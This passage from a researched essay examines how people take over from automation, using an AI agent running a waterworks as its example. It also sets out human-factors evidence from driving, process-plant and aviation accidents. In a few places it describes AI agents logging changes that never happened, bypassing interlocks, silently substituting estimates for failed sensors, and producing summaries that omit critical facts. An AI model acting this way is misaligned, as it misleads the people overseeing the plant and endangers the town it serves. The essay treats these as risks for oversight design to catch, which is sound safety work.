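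A glance is an imperfect measure of understanding, because a driver can look in a mirror and take nothing in. Despite the delay, when something critical happened just after the request, drivers who had been using the automation braked as promptly as the manual drivers and kept similar distances from the vehicles ahead.

The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) describes a simulator study of 97 people who took over driving after activities such as watching a film, doing a puzzle or pretending to eat popcorn. They looked mostly at the road and the speedometer and rarely checked their mirrors. Some looked to the car's display for information. Some people with a phone kept using it while they started to drive, so they took over quickly but badly.

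These drivers lacked situation awareness, which means perceiving the relevant facts, understanding them and foreseeing what follows. The department also cites an experiment in which Lu and colleagues showed people videos of a three-lane road and asked them to reconstruct the traffic. The viewers needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to place the vehicles adequately, and 20 seconds or more to judge their relative speeds. A caretaker may likewise read a tank level at once but need much longer to see that it is falling.

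Takeover time is a weak indicator of how well a person understands the situation. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers with better situation awareness looked up and pressed the mode switch sooner, but their awareness did little to help explain when they made their first deliberate control input.

Stable control takes time too. In the simulator study *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, the variation in drivers' steering levelled off only in measurements starting about eight seconds after the takeover. Their skin conductance, which rises when a person is tense or alert, was still changing in the last measurements compared, which started at 12 seconds, so a person can still be keyed up after their steering has steadied.

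On real roads, there is a similar lag between taking control and getting out of danger. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers from systems that assist with steering and speed. They examined 2,031 cases in which the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5 percent of these cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, time to collision reached its lowest point on average about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

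This doesn't show that the drivers made things worse, because a car already closing on another takes time to slow down. These drivers were also supposed to be watching the road, and most had started to brake or steer before the automation disengaged. But a designer who measures a takeover only up to the first control action would miss the most dangerous moment. At the waterworks the lag would be longer, since dirty water already in the pipes keeps moving after the caretaker closes a valve upstream.

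### Why people are slower when they have more time

Longer time budgets lead to longer takeover times. In an experiment by Gold and colleagues, included in a review by Liang and colleagues, drivers took over in an average of 2.10 seconds with a 5-second budget and 2.89 seconds with a 7-second budget. Wu and colleagues tested budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds and got averages of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds, so the effect seems to level off.

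Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can take over from how fast they need to. A driver with time to spare checks the mirrors and adjusts the seat before taking the wheel. With little time, the same driver grabs the wheel and brakes hard. The slower takeover is often better because the driver uses the extra seconds to find out what is happening.

Part of the difference may come from how researchers calculate the average. Someone who has not reacted when the simulated car crashes has no takeover time, so the average leaves them out. A short time budget therefore removes the slowest people from the data, and Zhang and colleagues note that this makes the reported means too low.

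More notice may not always help. Liang and colleagues propose that results improve with more notice up to a point and then decline, because drivers come to treat an early request as a false alarm or go back to what they were doing. This is a hypothesis for others to test, and they have less evidence for the decline than for the improvement. In one study they cite, older people preferred 45 seconds' notice to 15. An agent running a plant should probably warn the caretaker early and say how much time there is, since a warning with no deadline is easy to ignore.

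### The slowest person in a hundred

If a designer allows only the average takeover time, a large share of people won't have enough. A few people need several times as long as most. Eriksson and Stanton, cited by Wang and Zhou, measured non-urgent takeovers that took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

A log-normal distribution is a convenient way to represent such a tail. It assumes that the logarithms of the times follow the familiar bell curve. Suppose that takeover times have a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 1.5 seconds. The spread σ and centre μ of the logarithms are then:

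σ² = ln(1 + (1.5 ÷ 3)²) = ln 1.25 ≈ 0.223, so σ ≈ 0.472

μ = ln 3 − σ² ÷ 2 ≈ 1.099 − 0.112 = 0.987

On a bell curve, 99 percent of values lie below the centre plus 2.326 times the spread. Turning that logarithm back into seconds gives:

e^(0.987 + 2.326 × 0.472) ≈ e^2.086 ≈ 8.05 seconds

The slowest 1 percent therefore take more than about 8 seconds, nearly three times the mean. About 41 percent of people are slower than the mean, and about 2 percent would miss a seven-second deadline. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put the cutoff for the slowest 1 percent at 6.5 seconds, which is too low if the distribution has a long tail of slow takeovers.

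The numbers in this example are realistic. In the 14 studies that reported both figures, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was 1.123 times the median, the time that half the people beat. The log-normal distribution above gives 1.118. They also found that studies with longer mean times had larger standard deviations, so making a takeover harder tends to lengthen the tail as well as the average. They showed that a log-normal curve fits the means of different studies, but this doesn't prove that it fits the individual drivers within one study. They also warn that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a sleeping driver, which cannot be predicted from their data.

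In Kuehn and colleagues' experiment, it took 7 to 8 seconds for 90 percent of the Tetris players to switch off the automation, so even 8 seconds would be too short for this group. If their times had the same relative spread as in the example, the slowest 1 percent would need about 12 seconds.

### Ten seconds and half a second

UN Regulation 157 sets an international standard for automated lane-keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed on motorways without the driver watching. The Department for Transport describes a version for speeds up to 60 km/h. When the system approaches its limits, it issues a transition demand, the regulation's name for a takeover request, and pauses anything on the car's own screens that is unrelated to driving. The driver then has at least 10 seconds to take over. If the driver does nothing, the car brings itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable,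 stopped state. For an event the system knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond.

Ten seconds is not enough for everyone. Some people in the department's study took longer, but they didn't know about the limit and had been told to take over when they felt ready and safe. Even putting the lid back on a pen caused delay. In Kuehn and colleagues' experiment, the automation had to stop the car in some cases because the driver hadn't taken over after 10 seconds. The regulation is defensible because it doesn't rely on every driver being ready within the limit. After that, an automatic stop protects those who need longer.

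Some cars give far less notice. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real vehicles in situations that their driver assistance could not handle. When the cars drifted out of their lanes, one issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane and the other 0.47 seconds before. Both times are shorter than 0.69 seconds, the shortest of the 520 mean takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected. A driver who relied on either request would be handed responsibility for the car but would almost certainly respond too late, so only a driver who was already watching the road could prevent the departure.

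### From the driver's seat to the waterworks

The people in these experiments had big advantages over the caretaker. They could drive, were awake and had the controls within reach. They knew a takeover would come, and most had practised one that day. The automated part of the drive was usually short, lasting under a minute in Liang and colleagues' experiment, about five minutes in Kuehn and colleagues' and two to four minutes in the Department for Transport's. Kuehn and colleagues also mention early results from a follow-up study in which drivers with no secondary task could not stay alert during long automated drives.

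A caretaker may have to wake up, cross the site, unlock a door and find the right screen before doing anything a driver does in the first three seconds of a takeover. The caretaker then has to learn what the controls do, while a driver already knows that the brake slows the car. Stress makes that learning harder. The times measured in seconds therefore can't serve as design figures for the waterworks, except as a minimum for the last step, when a person who is ready and knows the control decides to use it.

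The direction of the effects is more likely to carry over than their size. A caretaker will probably respond sooner to a sound than to a silent screen, sooner with empty hands than with full ones, and sooner on a second takeover than on the first. The gap between taking control and understanding the situation should also carry over, and it is probably much wider for someone who has never run the plant. If the "Manual" button works at once, the caretaker can have full control of the waterworks long before knowing what needs to be adjusted.

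The earlier lesson about averages matters even more here. The owner has to compare the slowest takeovers with the process safety time, which is the time between a failure and the harmful event if nobody does anything. Suppose caretakers in drills at the waterworks took an average of six minutes to reach the screen and close the outlet valve, with a standard deviation of three minutes. With the same log-normal shape as before, one caretaker in a hundred would need more than 16 minutes. If dirty water reaches the storage tank in 20 minutes, that caretaker has less than four minutes to spare for a jammed valve or a wrong turn in the dark.

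The calculation also assumes that someone will respond. Zhang and colleagues could not include drivers who never responded, and a drill with a willing caretaker doesn't test what happens when the caretaker is off sick or doesn't hear the alarm. No time budget is long enough in those cases, so the plant needs a way to reach a safe state without human help.

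## Showing the state of the plant

Having enough time is of little use if the screen shows the plant's state incorrectly. On 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania lost more than two hours because a light in the control room misled them. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling circuit opened when the pressure rose, as it should, but did not close when the pressure fell, so cooling water drained out. According to the October 1979 report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. The plant had no such light until the same valve stuck open a year earlier.

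The light was one of several causes. Other readings pointed to a leak, but the operators did not act on them. They saw a high water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling circuit, and feared that the whole system was filling up, so they cut the emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve open, if the operators had not reduced that flow. It also blamed poor training and inadequate procedures. Still, the operators were trained people with a full control room, and a caretaker would have even less reason to doubt the light.

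### What the valve was told and what it did

For each important valve and pump, the screen should show the control system's command, the state measured by a sensor, and any mismatch between the two. At the waterworks, the screen might read "Outlet valve: told to close at 02:51. Still open."

Any comparison of a valve's commanded and measured positions has to allow for the time the valve takes to move. If the outlet valve needs 40 seconds to close, the screen should show "closing" for those 40 seconds and report a disagreement only if the valve is still not closed afterwards. Otherwise, every normal movement will produce a false warning. Where no sensor exists, the screen should show "not measured", because a blank space or a green symbol would suggest that nothing is wrong.

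A valve's displayed position can also be wrong. One of the causes of a 1994 refinery explosion was a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open, according to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. A second measurement of a different kind helps. A flow meter in the pipe is unlikely to fail in the same way as a switch on the valve, and it measures the flow, which is what matters to the town.

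### 275 alarms in 11 minutes

An electrical storm upset the refinery at Milford Haven, in Wales, on the morning of 24 July 1994. Flammable liquid kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet was shut, then overflowed into pipework that could not hold it. About five hours after the storm, a pipe broke and the escaping cloud exploded, injuring 26 people. Two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds, according to HSE's full investigation report. The control system displayed 87 percent of its 2,040 alarms as high priority.

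The operators therefore had little chance of finding the warning that mattered among so many. HSE also criticises the control-room graphics, which gave no adequate overview of the process, and the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The same problem occurred on a smaller scale at Three Mile Island, where more than 100 alarms sounded early in the accident, with no way to separate the important ones. The printer that recorded them fell more than an hour behind and then jammed.

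The IChemE Safety Centre, a chemical engineering body, defines an alarm flood in its guidance *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) as alarms arriving faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

The usual targets for alarm rates come from EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, an American standard. In steady running, an operator should get about one alarm every ten minutes, on the reasoning that a person needs roughly that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the reading recover. For a major upset, EEMUA 191 allows fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. The alarm rate at Milford Haven was about 25 times that limit.

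Many plants fall well short of these targets. Human Factors 101 quotes an account of investigators at the oil company Esso counting 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift. The IChemE Safety Centre says most alarm systems fail during upsets, when operators need them most. It also says the benchmarks suit large plants with central control rooms and smaller sites should adjust them. For someone who cannot diagnose faults, the right number of alarms is probably close to one.

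### Sorting alarms and hiding them

Plants reduce alarm floods by removing alarms that nobody needs, then prioritising, grouping and suppressing the rest. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* holds that every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out, which is a useful test for deciding what to remove. An alarm that calls for no action belongs in a log or on a second screen.

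The guidance recommends giving about 80 percent of alarms low priority, 15 percent medium and 5 percent high. At Milford Haven, 87 percent were high priority, which is too many for the label to help anyone decide which alarms to deal with first.

Grouping alarms is useful because one fault usually sets off several. When the dosing pump at the waterworks reaches its maximum, the pump, the settling tank and the filters may each trigger an alarm. One heading, "Not enough coagulant", could cover them all. *OperAItor* (2026), which describes language-model agents running a simulated chemical plant, argues that the right response depends on the underlying condition of the process, so an operator should not treat each alarm as a separate problem. But someone has to foresee the fault to write the heading, and a wrong heading could mislead a stressed person more than separate alarms would.

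A simpler technique stops an alarm from switching on and off when a reading hovers near its limit. In *OperAItor*, a high alarm with threshold L and margin h follows this rule:

alarm starts when reading ≥ L

alarm clears when reading < L − h

Suppose the waterworks has an alarm for cloudy treated water that turns on at 0.8 turbidity units and, with a margin of 0.1, stays on until the reading falls below 0.7. The margin stops the alarm from switching on and off repeatedly when the reading hovers around 0.8, but a caretaker who sees an active alarm beside a reading of 0.75 may conclude that the alarm is broken. The screen should therefore show "recovering" when the alarm is still on and the reading has fallen to between 0.7 and 0.8.

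Acknowledging an alarm silences it without changing anything in the plant. A trained operator knows this, but a caretaker who presses "Acknowledge" and hears the siren stop may reasonably think the problem has gone. Designers should label the button "Silence" and make the screen show, once the siren stops, that the fault remains.

Suppression keeps an alarm from appearing. Operators can shelve a nuisance alarm for a limited time, or designers can write logic that hides an alarm when it would be meaningless, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that is meant to be off. Either method can hide a real fault. *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Digital Control System* (2023), written for a particle accelerator's control room, describes an operator who bypassed an alarm and forgot about it until something else looked wrong. The alarms that should be off change with each experiment, and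 operators who have to bypass many of them keep personal lists.

Automatic alarm suppression can also repeat the mistake of Three Mile Island. Suppose the logic hides the low-flow alarm whenever the dosing pump has been told to stop. If an agent stops the pump by mistake, no coagulant enters the water, and the same command hides the alarm that would have revealed the error. The logic should instead check whether the process currently needs coagulant.

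### Overviews and physical balances

Cutting alarms does not by itself show anyone what state the plant is in. According to the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016), following EEMUA 191 may mean reducing alarms by a factor of ten, and organisations struggle to do this while keeping operators aware of the plant's state.

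The usual way to show the state of a plant is an overview display, a single screen that stays in view and shows the few readings that describe the whole plant. Each reading has a fixed place and appears against its normal range, with a short trend line. An operator can then notice a reading drifting before any alarm sounds.

Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design: Theoretical Foundations*, proposed going further. A conventional screen draws the pipes and pumps with a number beside each, and the operator has to work out how the numbers relate. An ecological interface also shows the physical balances and limits that connect them. For the town's storage tank, the main balance is:

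change in stored water per hour = inflow − outflow

Suppose the tank holds 1,200 cubic metres and the town draws 200 an hour. The level stays constant while the works supplies 200 an hour. Once the caretaker closes the outlet valve, the inflow stops and the water lasts 1,200 ÷ 200 = 6 hours. If the tank has a floor area of 300 square metres, its level should fall by 200 ÷ 300 = 0.67 metres an hour, or about 11 centimetres in ten minutes.

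That figure also helps to check the valve. If the town is still drawing water and the level holds steady, water is still coming in, whatever the valve's position switch shows. If the level falls faster than expected, the tank may be leaking or a meter may be wrong. A designer can draw the inflow and outflow as two bars with a line joining their ends. The line slopes when the level should be changing, so nobody has to do the arithmetic.

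A similar display might have helped at Three Mile Island by plotting the coolant's temperature and pressure against the boiling point of water. The operators did not recognise that the coolant was boiling. The boiling is why the level in one tank could be high while the core was short of water.

Experiments support the idea, with limits. In *Inducing Effective Operator Control Through Ecological Interface Design*, Pawlak and Vicente (1996) had two groups spend about a month running a simulated plant that heats water in two reservoirs. One group saw only the equipment and its settings, and the other also saw the balances of water and energy. The groups did equally well in normal operation, but the group that saw the balances detected faults faster and diagnosed them more accurately.

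*Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Nuclear Process Control* (Burns et al., 2008) repeated the comparison in a more realistic setting, with licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator. Ecological displays improved situation awareness in scenarios that had no written procedure, mainly while the operators were still detecting the problem. In the other conditions the displays gave no clear benefit, and on some measures operators did worse with them.

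This is encouraging, because the caretaker has no procedure either. But the operators were professionals, and Pawlak and Vicente's participants had weeks of practice. Even long practice may not be enough. Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente (1998), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Effects of Ecological Interface Design on Deep Knowledge*, followed six people for six months and found that the ecological display could help users understand the plant more deeply, but only if they thought about its feedback.

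None of these experiments tested someone seeing the plant for the first time. For the caretaker, it is safer to have the display calculate and show the answer, "The town has about six hours of water", and to keep the diagram on a second screen for an engineer.

### The list of departures from normal

Before an agent hands over a plant, it may have spent hours changing targets, silencing alarms or starting jobs it did not finish. If it has the authority, it may also have bypassed an interlock, which is an automatic rule that prevents an unsafe action, such as running a pump when its supply tank is empty. Each change may have been sensible at the time, but a newcomer cannot see them because a changed target looks the same on the screen as an ordinary one.

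The display therefore needs a list of departures from normal, like the private lists at the accelerator but kept by the control system. To build it, the owner first records an approved baseline of targets, alarm settings and interlocks. A simple program outside the agent then compares the controllers' actual settings with this baseline every few seconds and lists the differences. On the night of the muddy river, the list might look like this:

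| Departure | Normal | Now | What the caretaker should know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coagulant dose | 20 mg per litre | 45 mg per litre, pump at maximum | Leave it, because the river is muddy |
| Pressure alarm on filter 2 | On | Silenced since 01:40 | No alarm will sound if the filter blocks |
| Empty-tank interlock on the dosing pump | On | Bypassed since 23:15 | The pump could run dry, so tell the engineer |
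| Washing of filter 3 | Not running | Stopped at step 3 of 5 | Leave the filter shut |

The program should read the plant's state from the controllers, not from the agent's log, because the log may include changes that never happened, as in Joo and Kim's tests. The log is still useful for finding out who made a change. CISA and its partners advise owners to record an AI system's actions under an identity separate from any ordinary user or machine, so an engineer can later tell the agent's changes from the day shift's.

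Unfinished jobs are harder to detect, because comparing settings shows which valves are in unusual positions but not why. A conventional controller running the filter wash tracks which step it has reached, but if the agent runs the wash by sending one command after another, the plan may exist only in the agent's memory and be lost when the agent stops. Owners could require the agent to register each job, its steps and a safe point to pause with the control system before sending the first command.

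The baseline can go out of date, because what is normal in January may be wrong in August. An outdated baseline could fill the list with sixty trivial differences, again giving the person too much to read. The list should start with the departures that affect what the person must do now. It should not have a button that resets everything to the baseline, because the normal coagulant dose would be dangerous on the night the river turns brown.

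### Language-model summaries

Some developers want a language model to do this sorting and explaining. That could help grid operators like those described in Singhvi's *Control Center of the Future*, who need complex queries to relate facts held in separate databases. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, has built an assistant called aLLarMa to answer questions typed in plain English. A language model turns each question into a database query, then rewrites the matching records as a short explanation. EPRI (2026) shows the explanation next to a table and a diagram of the data.

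NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), from a US national laboratory, presents a tool that adds location, priority and time to act to each alarm. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), a language model connected to a reactor test rig detected impossible readings, such as negative flow rates. A simple rule could also catch a negative flow, but a model may be able to catch inconsistencies that nobody wrote a rule for.

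EPRI's claim that its guardrails eliminate hallucinations (plausible but false output) is too strong for the whole process. The model might write a query that leaves out silenced alarms, making the table accurate but incomplete. It might also omit or distort something when it rewrites the results as text. Showing the table beside the text lets an expert catch the second kind of error but not the first, and a caretaker would probably miss both.

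*PS-HalluBench* (2026), a set of questions about electricity networks, tests for numerical errors, invented connections, misjudged limits, acceptance of a false premise and failure to admit that information is missing. Accepting a false premise seems especially dangerous in a handover, because a caretaker might ask why the outlet valve is shut when it is open and get a convincing explanation.

Omissions are harder to spot than false statements. Suppose the agent's summary at the waterworks reads: "River turbidity rose after heavy rain. The coagulant dose was increased twice. Treated water is within limits." Every sentence is true, but the summary leaves out that the pump has reached its maximum, which is why the caretaker is there. CISA and its partners warn that people who rely too much on AI can miss safety-critical information when the AI misses it.

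There is little evidence on how well operators perform with such summaries. *AlertGuardian* (2026) compared language-model summaries of cloud computing alerts with incident reports to check whether they correctly identified the need for action and the root cause. Two engineers also rated the summaries for relevance and usefulness in deciding what to do. Large models did well, but the ratings measure experts' opinions of the summaries, not what people do after reading them, and results from a data centre may not apply to a waterworks. EPRI lists faster decisions as a benefit of aLLarMa but reports no trial with operators. The tool's version for novices gives longer explanations with more context, which may suit a trainee at a desk, but a frightened caretaker needs shorter explanations with less context.

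A more promising use is to write the text in advance. In *Automating Cause-Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (2026), a small, older model explained each fault in a process plant using only structured data on the fault, the equipment and the required action. A qualitative check found no invented equipment or failures. Because the text comes from a fixed table of faults, an engineer can review every sentence before anyone depends on it.

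The key readings should therefore go from the sensors through the basic controllers to the display without passing through the agent. If the agent stops, invents a value or leaves something out, the display will still show the correct water cloudiness and valve position, as long as the sensors work. CISA and its partners also recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, including their own senses, and the caretaker can do this without training by looking at the water.

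### A first screen for the caretaker

The following screen is an untested example for a situation where the dosing pump has just reached its maximum and the treated water is getting cloudier.

| Item | What the caretaker sees | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | "The water is getting dirty and the works cannot correct it. Dirty water may reach the town's tank at 03:10." | Rule in the basic controllers |
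| Action | "Close the outlet valve", with a photograph, its location and an arrow | Text written by an engineer in advance |
| Time gained | "The town will then have about 6 hours of water." | Tank level and flow meter |
| Result | "Valve open. Water still flowing to the tank." | Position switch and flow meter |
| Water quality | A bar showing 0.9, with the limit marked at 1.0 and an upward arrow | Turbidity meter |
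| Warning | "Leave filter 3 shut. Its wash is unfinished." | List of departures |
| Agent | One line with its mode and next action | Controllers where possible |
| Help | The duty engineer's number and a call button | Fixed text |

The problem and the action take up the top half of the screen. The result line changes only when the measurements do. After the caretaker turns the wheel, the line should read "Valve closed. No water flowing to the tank." If the switch shows a closed valve but the meter still shows flow, it should read "Water is still getting through. Call the engineer now."

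Closing the outlet is safe only if the pumps that bring in river water also stop. Otherwise water keeps entering the works with no way out, much as liquid kept entering the closed vessel at Milford Haven. The controllers should stop the pumps automatically, and the screen should use a flow meter reading to show whether they have stopped. If they haven't, the next instruction on the screen should be to stop them.

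This screen leaves out three of the four departures because the caretaker can do nothing useful about them. The second screen, for the engineer on the phone, shows them with the full alarm list and the forty readings. It also shows the agent's summary, marked with the time the agent wrote it.

The layout works only for faults that someone anticipated. For any other fault, the controllers need a default screen with the engineer's number at the top, a notice that the cause is unknown, and readings for the water quality and tank level.

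## Showing which mode the agent is in

The caretaker's first screen shows the agent's mode on a single line. That line matters because the same button can do different things in different modes. Mode confusion occurs when a person believes the system is in one mode but it is actually in another. The person may then carry out an action correctly and still get the wrong result.

### What pilots missed

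Most of the research is about airliners with a flight management system, a computer that can fly a programmed route from climb to landing. Pilots choose among modes that control direction, height and speed, and short labels on a display show which modes are active. Sarter and Woods (1993) studied how pilots of the Boeing 737-300 coped with these modes in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*.

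Researchers sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. About two thirds of the respondents agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45 percent agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Pilots with a surprise to report may have been more likely to reply. The researchers also watched ten crews in training. They then had 20 pilots, 14 of them experienced on the aircraft, fly a one-hour simulated trip with situations chosen to expose gaps in their knowledge.

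Most pilots handled routine tasks, such as changing the route, without difficulty. They did much worse when asked how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots. At that speed the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, is still driving the levers towards takeoff power. If a pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting the autothrottle, the levers will move forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots did not mention disconnecting it. One of the four who did thought it was standard procedure and did not know why it was necessary.

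Seven pilots could not name any way to leave the automatic approach mode, which a pilot might have to do at once to avoid another aircraft. The researchers also switched off the simulated glideslope, a radio signal that guides the descent. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the main display, where the only sign was that some symbols had disappeared. This is another reason for a plant display to show "not measured" instead of a blank.

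### Changes that nobody commanded

Early research on mode errors dealt mainly with devices such as word processors, which change mode only when the user does something. A flight management system also changes mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a target height or is about to fly too slowly. Pilots in the survey described 28 surprises caused by these automatic changes. Most often, they had selected a rate of climb or descent that took the aircraft outside its speed range. The system then switched modes to correct the speed, which could sharply change the rate of climb or descent.

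Mode changes that the system makes by itself are the hardest to notice because nothing prompts the person to look. Someone who presses a button has a reason to check the result, but a pilot has to predict an automatic change in order to look at the right label at the right time. Only 5 of the 20 pilots could predict both of the main labels that appear during takeoff. The resulting mistake is also harder to catch because it is a failure to act.

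Woods and Sarter (1998) report in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* that crews usually discover they have misunderstood what the automation is doing when the aircraft behaves unexpectedly, such as by flying through the height where it should have levelled off. By then there may be too little time to recover. They found that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediate instruction, the user has gaps in understanding, and the system gives weak feedback. An agent running a waterworks at night acts without immediate instructions, and the caretaker has gaps in understanding, so clear feedback is especially important.

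More experience may not solve the problem. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe analysed 178 airline pilots' explanations of puzzling events. For the simplest event, 83 percent of the pilots gave only sound explanations, compared with 21 percent for a descent calculated by the flight management computer. Neither flying experience nor the source of a pilot's training accounted for the differences between pilots. A short briefing is unlikely to give a caretaker this understanding if thousands of hours in the cockpit don't reliably produce it.

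### Pushing against the autopilot at Nagoya

On 26 April 1994, China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300, was approaching Nagoya, Japan. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), the first officer was flying by hand when he accidentally moved the lever that selects go-around mode, which pilots use to abandon a landing and climb away. Engine power increased and the aircraft rose above its normal path. The crew then engaged the autopilots while go-around mode was still on. On the captain's instructions, the first officer kept pushing the control wheel forward to bring the nose down.

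The autopilot was set to climb, and when the aircraft did not, the autopilot raised the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The control wheel moves only the hinged panels on the back of the stabiliser, so the first officer and the autopilot were working against each other with different parts of the tail. The harder he held the nose down, the further the autopilot tilted the stabiliser, until the stabiliser reached its limit.

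*The A300 Crash in Nagoya*, a synopsis of the accident, reports that the crew took about 40 seconds to disconnect the autopilot after noticing the mode. The first officer then stopped pushing and the captain took over, but the stabiliser was still set to raise the nose. The aircraft pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed. Seven of the 271 people on board survived, according to NTSB (1994), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board.

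The aircraft was in go-around mode with the autopilot flying, but the crew acted as if they were still making a manual approach, in which pushing the wheel lowers the nose and nothing pushes back. The captain noticed a cue showing the actual mode, but this wasn't enough. A pilot can know the name of a mode, and therefore what the aircraft is set to do, without knowing how it will respond to a push on the wheel or how to make it stop.

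FlightGlobal's *Japan blames Airbus and China Airlines for 1994 Nagoya airport* reports that the commission blamed the design of the flight-control computers as well as the crew and their training. Airbus had already recommended modifying these computers but had not made the change mandatory, and China Airlines had planned to make it when the computers next needed repair.

Something similar could happen at the waterworks if a caretaker partly closes a valve by hand and the agent speeds up a pump to restore the flow. A label such as "Flow control: auto" would be accurate but of little help. The screen should show a warning that the agent is still controlling the pump and will counteract changes made by hand, and it should show which button stops the agent.

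### The ship that lost its satellites

The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes a cruise ship whose autopilot steered by positions from a GPS receiver. About an hour after the ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995, the antenna cable came loose and the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and compass heading. The estimate didn't account for the wind and current pushing the ship west. Some 33 hours later, the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 nautical miles off its route. None of the 1,509 people on board were hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

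The GPS receiver was using dead reckoning, but the officers believed it was giving them satellite positions. When the mode changed, the receiver chirped for one second and began to show the letters "SOL" and "DR". The officers had seen these letters before and knew what they meant. But the letters were very small, and the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console. The console looked the same in both modes. An officer read the ship's coordinates from the GPS every hour to plot them on a chart, but for more than a day none of them noticed the letters.

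The ship also had a loud alarm for unreliable positions. It compared the receiver's position with one the autopilot calculated by dead reckoning, and sounded if they differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was using dead reckoning too, both positions came from the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed and the alarm stayed silent. The alarm had sounded in earlier GPS faults and the crew had come to rely on it, so its silence probably reassured them.

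Part of the problem was a mismatch between two manufacturers' equipment. Raytheon's receiver marked its dead-reckoning positions as invalid but still labelled them as GPS data. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a failed receiver to send blank or unchanging positions, so it had not programmed the autopilot to check for the invalid mark.

Comparing the GPS position with an independent one would probably have caught the error early. The ship had a working Loran-C receiver, which finds its position from radio stations on land. The ship drifted 17 miles off course in 33 hours, or about half a mile an hour. Near Bermuda, GPS and Loran-C normally differed by up to a mile, so an alarm comparing them might have needed a limit of two miles to avoid false warnings. If the drift was steady, the alarm would have sounded after about four hours, leaving 29 hours to correct the course.

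The crew had other chances to notice the problem. They had left the depth alarm at zero, the setting used in port. At its usual setting, it might have warned them 40 minutes before the grounding. The second officer did not see an expected buoy but told the captain he had, partly because the GPS showed the ship on course.

An agent at the waterworks could hide a failed sensor in the same way. If the turbidity meter stops and the agent substitutes an estimate, the number on the screen may look normal. The display should put "Estimated since 01:15" next to the number. Any program that receives the estimate should also have to pass on the warning.

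### Finding the disagreement on paper

In *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, Degani and Heymann describe a way to look for mode confusion before anyone uses a system. The designer draws the machine as a set of states, with arrows for the events that move it between them. The designer then draws a second model, in the same form, of what the display and instructions would lead a user to believe, and runs the two models together.

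Let *q* be the machine's state and *p* the state the person believes it is in. An event moves the machine to a new state, *q′*. What happens to the belief depends on what the person perceives:

Person perceives a change: (*q*, *p*) → (*q′*, *p′*)

Person perceives nothing: (*q*, *p*) → (*q′*, *p*)

In the second case, the machine has changed modes but the person believes it is still in the old one. In an intermediate case, the person notices that something happened but cannot tell which of several events it was.

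The designer checks the combined model for two kinds of fault. In an error state, the machine's actual state differs from what the caretaker believes in a way that matters for the task. Blocking occurs when the machine does something that the caretaker's model has no step for. The caretaker's model can differ from the machine's in any detail that doesn't affect the task, so the caretaker doesn't need a complete picture of the plant.

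Suppose the agent at the waterworks has two modes. In direct mode, it sends each command when the plant needs it, and the "Pause" button stops the pumps. In scheduled mode, it has a queue of timed commands, and "Pause" blocks only new commands, so the queued ones still run. The agent switches to scheduled mode whenever it queues a job, but the screen does not show the change. The caretaker believes the pumps are either running or stopped, and that "Pause" stops them.

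| Event | Machine | Caretaker's belief | Agree about the pumps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Direct mode, pumps running | Running | Yes |
| Agent queues a job, unseen | Scheduled mode, pumps running | Running | Yes |
| Caretaker presses "Pause" | Scheduled mode, new commands blocked, pumps running | Stopped | No |

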